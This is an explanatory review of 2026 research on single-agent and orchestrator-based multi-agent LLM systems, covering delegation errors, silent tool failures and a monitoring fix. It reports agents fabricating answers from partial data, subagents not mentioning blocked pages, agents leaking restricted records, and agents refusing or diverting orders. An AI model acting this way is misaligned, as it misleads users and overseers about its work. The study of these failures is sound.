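With 100 tokens, the models hardly reason. The single agent had the best average at every budget from 500 tokens up. At 10,000 tokens, debate scored nearly as well, but the designs that divided the question were still 2.7 to 3.9 points behind. Dividing the question seems to have lowered scores more than using several agents did.

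The single agent often used far fewer tokens than the limit allowed. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used between 217 and 286 on average as a single agent and about twice as many with ordered steps, so the single agent performed better with less computation.

Tran and Kiela also compared the two systems question by question. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were:

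| | Split system right | Split system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Single agent right** | 265 | 124 |
| **Single agent wrong** | 72 | 714 |

Splitting the work fixed 72 of the single agent's 786 errors and created 124 new ones. The outcome therefore changed on 196 questions, although the overall ratio $A$ is only 1.07. For Qwen3-30B, splitting fixed 60 errors and created 96. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

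The reasoning logs contain some clues about the new errors. On the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the split system considered about ten people, places or other entities per question, compared with six for the single agent. Its reasoning contained the right answer only 19% of the time, compared with 43% for the single agent. In 23 cases, the split system wrote down the right answer but didn't give it as its final answer. At least some of those look like handoff errors, because the last agent had to pick the answer out of what the others had written. The single agent also dropped a right answer it had written down on nine of the 72 questions that only the split system got right.

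These questions are short, so the single agent never had to handle the kind of long context that gave the split system its advantage in Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment.

### More answers from one model

A developer with computation to spare can use *self-consistency*, which is simpler than a team of agents. The same model answers a question several times, and the developer takes the most common answer. This involves no handoffs, because no attempt uses another's output.

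Many reported successes of multi-agent systems depend on comparing a team with a single answer from one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies with 516 multi-agent configurations. A team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with a vote over several answers. Only 15 of those 53 original advantages were clearly larger than random variation. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than either a vote or a single agent with a matched budget.

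That average does not generalise to all multi-agent systems. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, the nine include work by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela, and many configurations were debates with no orchestrator. In the comparisons with matched resources, the average difference was only 1.2 points.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment that isolates the information lost in communication. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each saw two of six additional criteria that favoured the right one, so together they had all the evidence. After a debate they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing, while one agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. All five agents mentioned both of their additional criteria in only 6% of cases. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which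 is small and old, so stronger models may well share more.

### A division that worked

The largest reduction in errors comes from a study that is otherwise critical of multi-agent systems. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six automated frameworks, in which software designs the team and assigns the roles, with a vote over five answers from the same model. On difficult science questions, software repairs and web research, voting generally did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The frameworks did substantially better only on very hard mathematics, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the generated teams had duplicate roles, so in effect they asked the same question several times.

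Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a task that should suit a team. Each of its 588 problems gives 30 days of share prices for several companies, together with trades by several investors. The system must work out when each investor could have reached a profit or loss target, and which investor did so first or last. Each investor's case can be solved separately, and most of the price table is irrelevant to any one case.

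In the split system designed by hand for this task, one agent turns the question into a structured form. An ordinary Python program then sends each investor's case to an agent that extracts the relevant prices and another that does the calculations. The program compares the results and returns the winner.

The hand-designed system raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5%, cutting the failure rate from 43.0% to 3.5%, a ratio $A$ of about 0.08. The automated frameworks raised GPT-5's score by only 4.3 and 6.0 points. The hand-designed system also raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 26.1% to 36.1%, but it didn't improve the older GPT-4o's score because that model made too many mistakes within the subtasks.

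So a split system can remove nearly all of a strong model's errors. But the comparison is limited evidence about orchestrators, because code made the decisions an orchestrator usually makes once the first agent had filled in the form. That left few chances to choose the wrong specialist or misread a result. The designers could write that code because every problem had the same structure, which they knew in advance. Some of the gain may also come from the exact comparison at the end rather than from dividing the work.

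### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that extra agents help on tasks where a single agent scores below about 45%, and stop helping above that.

The threshold comes from two terms in their regression. The effect of adding agents is slightly positive (0.040), but it falls as the single-agent score rises (−0.236). The two terms cancel at a single-agent score of $0.040/0.236 = 0.17$ in the regression's standardised units, or about 45%.

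Neither term is well established. The negative term is statistically significant in the basic analysis ($p = 0.004$), but the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be correlated. After Kim and colleagues allowed for this, $p$ rose to 0.105. A separate correction for testing many coefficients gave $p = 0.084$. The positive term was never distinguishable from zero ($p = 0.487$), so the point at which the two terms cancel is very uncertain.

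Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the saturation effect their most robust finding. But the coefficient that holds up in both checks is the one for the single-agent score by itself. It is positive, so tasks on which a single agent does well tend to be tasks on which other systems do well too. This is unsurprising and doesn't show that extra agents stop helping.

They also checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark from the software and command-line tasks, and it was right in 15. But each time they compared the single agent with the best of four multi-agent arrangements, which makes a gain more likely. Considered alone, the orchestrator arrangement did less well. Of the six models that scored below 45% as single agents on Terminal-Bench, adding an orchestrator helped two, hurt two and made no difference to two.

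Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that gains from extra agents will seem to shrink as single-agent scores rise, even if the two are unrelated. If a single agent gets lucky on a set of 20 tasks, its score goes up and the apparent gain from extra agents goes down.

The share-price task is a clear exception to the rule. GPT-5 started at 57.0%, well above the threshold, and gained 39.5 points. Yang and Shi looked for exceptions below the threshold.

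### Customer service

Yang and Shi tested the rule on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves an airline, retail or telecom customer under a written company policy. Another model plays the customer and reveals information gradually. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has to change settings on a device, so the benchmark's designers call this setup "dual-control". Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations.

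The split system had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor. Its token budget was four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's token use per conversation, calculated separately for each model and type of customer.

The split system did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed Yang and Shi's technical checks, and tied in the other. The rule predicted gains in two of them, both in telecom, but GPT-5-nano fell from 32.7% to 19.3% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 34.0% to 12.0%. Without a token limit, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, and GPT-5-nano was still 10 points behind. The only clear gain in the study was 10 points for GPT-5-nano on airline tasks, after Yang and Shi changed the model that played the customer.

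Across the 13 combinations, the split system failed about twice as often as the single agent. It also failed in different ways:

| Outcome of 1,950 conversations | Single agent | Split system |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,362 | 768 |
| Made a change it shouldn't have | 55 | 43 |
| Ran out of budget | 0 | 666 |
| Never made a necessary change | 126 | 268 |
| Failed in another way | 407 | 205 |

Forbidden changes to a customer's records became slightly rarer with an orchestrator and a policy advisor, but the difference was well within chance, even though this setup should be good at preventing them. Hundreds of conversations ended before the system had finished the job. Some of the fall in the last row is only a change of label, because a failed conversation that ran out of budget is usually counted as a budget failure, whatever else went wrong.

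The split system was seriously flawed because its orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools and had to guess their names and required inputs. Of the orchestrator's orders to change a record, the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as written, below the 90% minimum Yang and Shi had set. About 13% named a tool that didn't exist, 19% used the wrong names for the inputs, and the database agent refused or diverted 41%. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised the share carried out as written to 72% in a trial with 18 orders, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this change. The results apply only to this design, and a better one might trail the single agent by less or even beat it.

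As a control, Yang and Shi gave a single agent the split system's cycle of planning and review, with the same token limit, but kept everything in one context. On telecom tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this agent succeeded 36.0% of the time, close to the ordinary single agent's 34.0% and far above the split system's 12.0%. With GPT-5-nano it scored 27.3%, against 19.3% for the split system. The split system's lower scores are therefore explained by the division of work or the missing tool descriptions that came with it, not by the extra planning alone.

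### Results on newer models

None of these studies includes the leading models of December 2026, and most of the results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. For example, the published results cited here for the hand-designed share-price system include no model newer than GPT-5.

Tran and Kiela repeated part of their experiment on several generations of Gemini, with no limit on thinking. Newer versions did better in both arrangements, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead.

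Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on web research. Adding an orchestrator raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 44%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. The regression had predicted a drop, from 52% for a single agent to 48% with an orchestrator. The simpler 45% rule did better, since none of the three models scored above 45% alone.

Yang and Shi's experiment also used Gemini 3 Flash, and splitting the work lowered its score from 80.7% to 55.3% on airline tasks and from 91.3% to 10.7% on telecom tasks. The same model gained 14 points with one orchestrator and lost 81 on telecom tasks with another. Its general ability can't explain that difference, but the task, the token limit and the design of the handoffs all differed between the two experiments, and any of them could have contributed.

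## What goes wrong when an orchestrator hands out work?

An orchestrator can spoil a task before any specialist starts work. It can pick the wrong specialist, keep a part it should have delegated, delegate a part before its inputs are ready, or send an instruction that is wrong or incomplete. For the rent question, it might ask a subagent without web access for the current rent, supply the price index from memory instead of delegating the lookup, request the summary before the figures arrive, or fail to specify one-bedroom flats.

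### Old facts and new facts

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave four models short lists of facts to look up. Each list consisted of the publication years of five books, the ages at which Nobel laureates received their prize, the economic growth of four countries, or the launch years of four products. The items on a list don't depend on each other, so the task is easy to divide. Kim and colleagues had found their largest gain from an orchestrator on financial questions, which can often be divided in the same way.

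Each dataset has two halves. One half asks about facts from 2021 or earlier, which the models may have learned in training. The other asks about facts that appeared after each model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which its training data ends. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. Each one worked in four set-ups:

- with no tools, answering from memory;
- as a single agent that searched the web and opened pages itself;
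- with *forced delegation*, in which an orchestrator had to send every item to a subagent that could search;
- with *optional delegation*, in which the orchestrator could answer an item itself if it knew the answer.

The orchestrator and its subagents ran the same model. The orchestrator couldn't search, and it saw only each subagent's final answer. These are the average accuracies over all models and datasets:

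| Set-up | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

The single agent did almost as well on new facts as on old ones, while both split systems lost about ten points. For forced delegation, the ratio $A$ of the two failure rates rose from 1.0 on old facts to about 1.4 on new ones.

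A smaller budget can't explain this, because the split systems had higher limits. For a list of five books, the single agent could run 10 searches and open 15 pages. The orchestrator could delegate 10 times, and each subagent could run two searches and open three pages, for a total of 20 searches and 30 pages.

The models differed widely, which can't be seen from the averages. On growth figures for 2025, GPT-5 scored 89% as a single agent, 43% with optional delegation and 35% with forced delegation. That one result accounts for more than a third of the nine-point gap between forced delegation and the single agent. Qwen, usually the weakest single agent of the four, did better with forced delegation in six of its eight comparisons, which fits the idea that splitting work helps weak models more than strong ones. Over all 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, forced delegation did worse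 than the single agent in 21 and better in 10.

### Answering from memory

When delegation was optional, the orchestrators answered 21% of the items from memory, sometimes incorrectly. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave the wrong author and year (2021) for *The Room on Rue Amélie*, but it found the right year, 2018, when it had to delegate.

Answers from memory about recent facts are almost certain to be wrong. But the system scored only two or three points lower when delegation was optional than when it was forced, so failure to delegate explains little of the loss. Even forced delegation didn't guarantee a search, because the subagents were told to use their tools only when they were unsure of the answer.

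### False details in the instruction

Much of the trouble with questions about books came from details the orchestrator added to the user's question. One user asked when *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, came out. The orchestrator, GPT-5, told its subagent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent answered 2015, which was right for the song but not for the novel.

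Stojanovska and colleagues used another language model to find such additions and then checked whether they were true. When GPT-5 delegated a question about a book and said what kind of work it was, its description was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for books published after its training cutoff. It seems to have matched unfamiliar titles to something familiar.

Single agents add false details too. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 said what kind of work a new title was, it was wrong every time, both in its own search queries and in its instructions to subagents. GPT-5's additions were more reliable in its own queries than in its instructions, but for new books only 63% of the additions to its queries were correct.

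A false guess probably does less harm when a single agent puts it in its own query, because the agent can compare the results with the user's request and try again. A subagent receives the guess as part of its task, with nothing to distinguish it from what the user said. GPT-5 sent one subagent to find the most notable film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator passed that on to the user.

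### Failures that the orchestrator never hears about

Mistaken titles can't explain GPT-5's poor results on economic growth, since there is little doubt about which country "Turkey" refers to. Gaps in the model's memory aren't enough to explain them either, because it got 98% of the 2019 growth figures right when forced to delegate, compared with only 38% from memory.

Blocked web pages may be part of the explanation. In one case, the orchestrator told a subagent to get a growth figure from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The subagent didn't mention this in its answer, so the orchestrator kept sending similar requests that failed for the same reason. A figure for 2019 is probably on many other pages, but one for 2025 may not be.

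Websites refused access in 13% of single agents' attempts to open a page and 17% of attempts under forced delegation. Single agents still answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation. A single agent sees the error message and can look elsewhere, whereas an orchestrator can change its plan only if the subagent reports the problem. But the affected items may not have been equally hard in the two set-ups, which could explain some of the difference.

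Some orchestrators also rejected correct answers. A subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator, gpt-oss-120b, gave the year as 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." However, orchestrators challenged only 0.3% of correct answers about old facts and 0.2% of those about new ones, far too few to explain a nine-point loss.

More often, an orchestrator sent out the same task again. This happened after 8.8% of subagents' correct answers about new facts. These repeats used up calls when there was no error to fix, though a second opinion can be worthwhile in other cases.

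### Two attempted fixes

Stojanovska and colleagues tried to fix two of these problems by changing the instructions. They told subagents to report every page they couldn't open, and tested this on the 2025 growth figures. GPT-5's accuracy with forced delegation rose from 35% to 44%, which closes about a sixth of the gap to the single agent. gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 73% to 64%. Even when a subagent reports a blocked page, the orchestrator can't search for another one itself, so it has to send out a new subagent, which may do no better.

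The other change was an instruction to avoid repeated searches. GPT-5's subagents often ran nearly the same search twice, changing only the word order or a synonym. The instruction had almost no effect. On book questions, the share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

Forbidding orchestrators to add details might not help, because true details are useful. One orchestrator added that *Sebring* was by Kristen Ashley, which helped the subagent find the right book. Instead, the orchestrator would have to separate what the user said from details it added, and label its additions as guesses.

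### Choosing the specialist

In these experiments all the subagents were identical, so the orchestrator couldn't choose the wrong one. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied a case where the choice matters. An orchestrator at a simulated company needs someone to review a software contract worth $180,000 a year. The hardest of the contract's three flaws to spot is a clause that lets the supplier's subcontractors handle data in any country, which looks harmless but breaks company policy. The candidates are a legal specialist, a commercial specialist and a general analyst, and only the legal specialist can open the policy documents. Each candidate describes its own ability, and the orchestrator picks one.

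In 149 of 240 episodes (62%), the orchestrator didn't pick the legal specialist. All ten models made this mistake, from GPT-5.6 Terra in 17% of episodes to Mistral Large 3 in 92%. The general analyst got 57% of the reviews and averaged 35% for detecting the crucial clause, while the legal specialist got 38% of the reviews and averaged 84%. A reviewer got half marks for flagging the clause without identifying the conflict with company policy.

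The general analyst does not seem to have got the job by overrating itself. Ma and colleagues had every candidate review the contract alone, with no competition or time pressure. They converted the candidates' self-ratings of low, medium and high into 0.33, 0.66 and 1, then subtracted the average score over the three flaws. The general analyst's average error was −0.001, while the commercial specialist overrated itself by 0.148.

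So the candidate most often wrongly given the job had rated its overall ability roughly accurately, but that rating didn't show that it would struggle with the one clause that required the policy documents. Models are often overconfident about their own work, but better calibration wouldn't have solved this problem, because the orchestrator needed to know which candidate could open those documents.

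It also had a strong reason to avoid the legal specialist. Its instructions said that a 12-hour deadline was its main performance measure, that it had already missed one deadline, and that it had spent 85% of its budget for specialists. The legal specialist had instructions to quote a turnaround of several days and mention a backlog. When the researchers removed the time pressure from the orchestrator's instructions, wrong choices fell from 23 in 30 episodes to 6. Adding a list of verified capabilities reduced them only to 16.

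Most of the wrong choices therefore seem to trade quality for speed, which the instructions encouraged. The 62% comes from one contract under conditions that made the mistake more likely, so it is not a good estimate of the rate in ordinary work. Few of the mistakes led to a bad approval. The warning about the clause disappeared and the contract went through in only 6 of the 240 episodes.

### A router that made no mistakes

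Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly opposite result in *OrchestraBench*. They wrote 26 short task descriptions and labelled each with the best way to handle it: call a tool, run code, break the task into parts or simply reason about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly for all 26 tasks in each of three runs.

They compared it with a simple rule, of a kind many companies use, that looked at keywords and tags attached to the task. The rule was right in all 16 cases where the tags fitted the task, but failed in all 10 where they were missing or misleading.

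This test was much easier than the contract review. Each description made the right choice clear. Even a basic program that compared the description's words with a sample text for each option, without using a language model, got 24 of the 26 right. No candidates described themselves, and no deadline favoured a worse choice. The test shows that a router should read the task itself instead of relying on tags, but it doesn't show how well a model chooses between specialists when it has to rely on their own accounts of what they can do.

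The sample is also too small to show that mistakes are rare. A score of 26 correct answers out of 26 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%, by the method Chen and colleagues use for their confidence intervals. An error rate that high would have cancelled the advantage of splitting in the worked example.

How much an orchestrator has to read can also matter. In *OptAgent*, Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026) built a system for managing energy use in buildings, with 11 specialists and 72 tools. In one version, the orchestrator received the full description of every tool at once and planned everything in one step. On average, it called on only 27% of the specialists that a task required. In another version, it first saw little more than the names, chose the specialists and tools it needed, and then read the details of those tools. It then called on 72% of the required specialists on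 average.

These averages include orchestrators with as few as 1.7 billion parameters. The strongest orchestrator in the study, GPT-4o-mini, did well in both versions. A current model would probably handle 72 tool descriptions, though perhaps not several thousand.

### Instructions with something missing

An accurate instruction can still leave out information the specialist needs. Ma and colleagues tested this with permissions. An employee asks an assistant a harmless planning question, which the assistant passes to a specialist in personnel, finance or security. The specialist can read the full record, but the employee is allowed to see only part of it. The assistant's message includes the question but not who is asking or what that person is allowed to see.

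Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 episodes. The specialist could have checked the employee's permissions with a tool for sending a question back, because the reply included the employee's identity and access rights. Specialists used the tool in only six episodes, and only after opening the record, for questions such as which financial year the employee meant. However, the tool's description did not mention access rights.

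The researchers designed the experiment so that the orchestrator passed on the question without the permissions, and they told the specialists to give complete answers. The experiment therefore shows how much damage such an omission can do, but not how often orchestrators make it.

They changed the harness so that every handoff had to include the employee's identity and a list of permitted fields, which the harness took from its own records. It rejected any handoff without them. In 20 new episodes with GPT-5.6 Sol, no restricted information got through, though a sample of that size can't rule out a leak rate of up to 16%. Any loss of usefulness is harder to judge, because the check on the answers looked only for a relevant keyword. In one episode the harness rejected three incomplete requests, and the assistant had to rely on a public directory instead.

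This worked better than the new instructions in *Lost in Delegation*, perhaps because the harness rejects incomplete forms, whereas an orchestrator can ignore an instruction to include certain details. The method only works for information that a designer can list in advance, so it can't cover every fact that might turn out to matter in an open-ended search.

Without such a check, specialists often fail to work out the missing details themselves. Chen and colleagues put a deliberately vague instruction into a chain of simple calculations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out what it meant and reached the right final answer in 30% of 30 runs. When they presented the same calculations as a loan application, which offered more clues, the success rate rose to 40%. Larger models weren't clearly better, since Opus 4.8 succeeded in 10% of runs and the small Haiku 4.5 in 20%. One model carried out every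 stage, so the experiment only simulates a handoff between agents.

### Missing and premature delegation

The clearest examples of delegation in the wrong order come from EntCollabBench, a benchmark that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*. It simulates a company in which 11 agents work in six departments, such as personnel, engineering and customer service. Each agent can use only the systems for its role, and every task involves at least two departments. Because there is no central orchestrator, the agent that receives a request does what it can and asks other agents for the rest, so any agent may have to delegate.

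In the records of these runs, agents repeatedly made three delegation errors: they failed to delegate a necessary step, passed on too little information, or delegated before the necessary material existed. The last two can look the same to the agent that receives the work, which may have to publish an article without the text or review code without knowing where the code is. Better instructions would solve the problem if the sender left out existing material, but if the material doesn't exist yet, the sender needs to wait.

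The agent that handled the company's help articles had the lowest success rate of the operational roles. It did considerably better when it received a task first than when it came at the end of a chain. Its own ability was the same in both positions, which suggests that many of its failures began with the agents before it.

The best of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the 300 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53% and GPT-5.4 42%. Individual agents did better, and with the strong models they often carried out more than 80% of their own parts correctly. Yu, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to delegation and coordination.

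Some of the difference between the two success rates would remain even with perfect handoffs, because a task succeeds only if every agent does its part correctly. We therefore can't use the difference to count the failures that handoffs caused. Records of individual runs are better evidence that handoff errors occur.

### When a specialist changes the plan

A specialist doesn't always do what the orchestrator asks. The database agent in the customer-service experiment carried out few orders exactly as written, but the orchestrator there couldn't see the tool descriptions. The orchestrator could see them in the building-energy system, where Jiang and colleagues examined 2,650 runs in which it specified the tools and their inputs. The specialists followed the plan in 82.7% of those runs.

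When specialists departed from the plan, they most often left out a tool call, and accuracy was much lower in these runs. The researchers conclude that letting specialists reason for themselves generally hurts. But "accuracy" here measures how closely a run matches a list of expected specialists, tools, steps and inputs, so a specialist that skips an expected tool loses points even if the tool was unnecessary. Specialists may also have been more likely to change a plan that was already bad. Only adjustments to a tool's inputs went with higher accuracy, and specialists should be well placed to make those.

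The plans seem to have been a bigger problem, since average accuracy was only 52.5% even when the specialists followed them. A stronger orchestrator improved results a great deal, even with very small specialists, while stronger specialists did little to help a weak orchestrator. The models in this study were all small or old by the standards of late 2026, the strongest being GPT-4o-mini. But it is plausible that the orchestrator mattered more, because even a capable specialist can do little with the wrong task.

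## What goes wrong when a tool's result comes back?

Suppose the orchestrator has picked the right tool for the rent question and sent it a correct request for the price index. What comes back can still lead to a wrong answer, in four ways:

- an *explicit failure*: the server is down, and the agent gets an error message;
- a *silent error*: the server returns the index for another country, in the usual format;
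- a correct result that the agent *misreads*, for example by taking the figure for 2016 instead of 2015;
- a correct result that the agent *ignores*, for example by using an inflation figure it remembers from training.

Only the error message gives the agent an obvious reason to stop. In the other three cases, the context looks the same as it would after a successful call. To catch a silent error, the agent needs something to compare the value with, such as a second source or a rough idea of what inflation has been. To catch its own misreading, it would have to reread the table without any sign that it had made a mistake.

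### With and without an error message

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how much an error message matters. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, while a program between the agent and its tools inserted one fault per run. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: the tool timed out, was missing, or rejected the name of an input. In the fourth, the call succeeded but the program altered the result, for instance by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

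Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of runs with an error message and 59% of runs with an altered value. The rates for the three failures that produced error messages were within one percentage point of each other, even though one calls for a retry, another for a different tool and the third for a rewritten request. The agents seem to have reacted more to the message itself than to what had gone wrong.

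The agents also reported a problem in 27% of runs where the call had worked normally, so some of the 59% may have been complaints about something else. If such false alarms are as common in runs with an altered value, the alteration itself prompted a report only about 44% of the time. On the other hand, an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as not noticing.

The altered values hardly changed what the agents did to the simulated files and bookings. But that measure doesn't cover what an agent tells the user, where a wrong figure would cause the most harm.

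### The same error for every model

Kraishan's agents chose their own steps, so each one encountered its fault at a different point and with a different history. One agent may already have evidence that contradicts the wrong value, while another may never make the affected call. It is therefore hard to tell whether one model handles silent errors better than another or just encountered an easier error.

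Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, solved this problem with recordings. They took nine e-commerce workflows that a company was already using, for jobs such as recommending products or coaching the host of a live sales stream. They ran them on inputs from real logs and recorded every tool call and result. Then they chose an intermediate value that later steps depended on and cut the recording at that point. They made three histories from each cut that differed only in that value. One contained the correct value, one contained a plausible wrong value, and one contained an obvious failure, such as an error message.

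Each of ten models received these histories, presented as its own work so far, and a question whose answer depended on the value. It then had up to 25 more steps to answer. The 167 such points produced 501 test cases, three for each point. The table gives the range over the ten models.

| Value in the history | Agent noticed a problem and acted on it | Agent solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | 72–83% |
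| Obvious failure | 47–59% | 51–56% |
| Plausible but wrong | 21–34% | 28–40% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a loss of roughly half, though most models lost slightly more, keeping on average 42% of the success rate they had with correct values. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, keeping 53%. All ten models did better after an obvious failure than after a silent error, by 9 to 26.5 percentage points. The rates of noticing are lower than Kraishan's partly because an agent also had to act on the problem, such as by repeating the call.

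In one case, GLM-5.2 had to choose between recommending finance and pet content to a user. The user had spent a long time on an article about stocks, but the altered history listed it as an article about cats. The model then looked at the user's videos, which were about comedy, daily life and public speaking. It took the lack of finance videos as support for pets, although there were no pet videos either. It recommended cat food and cat litter, even though the question mentioned the user's interest in news about CATL, a battery manufacturer.

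Agents that noticed the error often still failed the task. Those that called the original tool again solved 66% of tasks, compared with 39% for those that didn't. An agent could still fail after a successful repeat call. One agent recovered the correct start and end times of a sales stream and used them to fetch the viewers' comments. When another tool returned no information about the stream's stages, the agent made up a ten-minute opening stage and gave the wrong comment as its answer.

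The absolute success rates are probably too low, because the language model that graded the answers accepted 69 of a sample of 100, while a majority of human graders accepted 89. The comparison between the three histories is more reliable, because the same grader judged all of them. But the test was easier than real use in one way. Repeating the original call never returned the wrong value again, while a real tool with a bug or an outdated database would often return the same wrong value every time.

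### False answers and honest failures

An agent that can't get the data it needs may say so, which is usually far less harmful than giving a wrong answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) counted these two outcomes separately. They built 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and inserted nine kinds of fault. Every task had another route to the right answer.

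Over 2,100 runs with faults, the share of correct answers ranged from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of runs ended in a *fabrication*, a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly as accurate as DeepSeek-V4, at 63%, but about half of its failures were fabrications, compared with a sixth of DeepSeek-V4's.

The results also depended on the kind of fault. The table below covers five of the nine kinds, averaged over the four models. The last column, calculated from the other columns, gives the share of failures that were fabrications.

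| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication | Fabrications among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% | 63% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 37% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% | 37% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% | 20% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% | 16% |

When the system denied permission, agents almost never found the answer, but they usually said so. They fabricated answers much more often when they received partial data. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

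The 38.3% probably understates the danger, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the result already had only one row. If all the fabrications came from the remaining runs, the fabrication rate in those would be about 56%.

Kaynar and colleagues then kept the tool and the timing of the fault fixed and changed only the result the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35% of runs with a misleading partial result, 20% with a valid but empty one and 16% with an explicit refusal. This is good evidence that the content of the result caused the difference. Half a table, unlike a refusal, contains figures that an agent can build an answer on.

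They also conclude that the kind of fault affects fabrication more than the model does. In their data, the kind of fault explains only about 6% of the variance in fabrication, and the model about 4%. They tested only four models, two of them old, so the order could easily be different in another sample.

All these agents worked alone, but the results are worrying for split systems. When a tool times out, the agent sees an error message, yet in about 15% of such runs it ends with a fabricated answer. If the agent were a subagent, that explicit error would become a silent one for an orchestrator that receives only the final message. Something similar happened in *Lost in Delegation*, where the subagent never mentioned the blocked website.

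### A monitor that checks the answer

To reduce fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor. Once an error had appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed each step and could send the agent advice. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code checked whether the main figures appeared in any tool output and recalculated any sums, averages and counts. The model then checked that the answer addressed the original question. An agent that failed a check could revise its answer once.

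With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Most of the improvement remained when the final check used only code. An earlier version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. A model that doesn't know the right answer has little basis for that judgement, while code can at least compare the answer with the tool outputs.

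That comparison helps little when the outputs are incomplete. With partial data, the fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor did not act in 224 of those 324 runs because no error message had appeared. The code check had the same weakness, because $32,000 was the correct sum of the rows the agent had received.

The monitor also required many extra model calls, averaging 6.4 per run to review an agent that took about 11 steps. Kaynar and colleagues didn't test Sonnet 4.6 on the tasks by itself, so part of the gain may just come from involving a stronger model.

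### Asking agents to be careful

An instruction to be careful would take far fewer resources, and it looked promising in an early study. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models of that time, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, simple arithmetic problems and a calculator's output. When the output was wrong, the models often copied it and made up a justification. Accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with the best result without a calculator. A warning that the tool could make mistakes raised accuracy by up to 30%.

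The warning was tested under unusually favorable conditions. Each problem involved a single value, the warning was about that value, and the models could often do the arithmetic themselves. Later studies put the wrong value in the middle of a longer task, and often chose one that the model couldn't work out on its own, such as a user's interests. They also checked whether the agent recovered after noticing the error.

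Instructions helped much less in those studies. Kraishan told two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they had expected. The models noticed altered values in 59.6% of runs, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never to invent a value. The fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but rose from 38% to 40% when the data was partial. An agent that doesn't know its data is incomplete has no reason to think the instruction applies.

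Zhang and colleagues went further and made three models consider whether to trust each tool result before using it. All three noticed more silent errors and repeated more calls, and GLM-5.2 repeated calls more than three times as often. But success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise.

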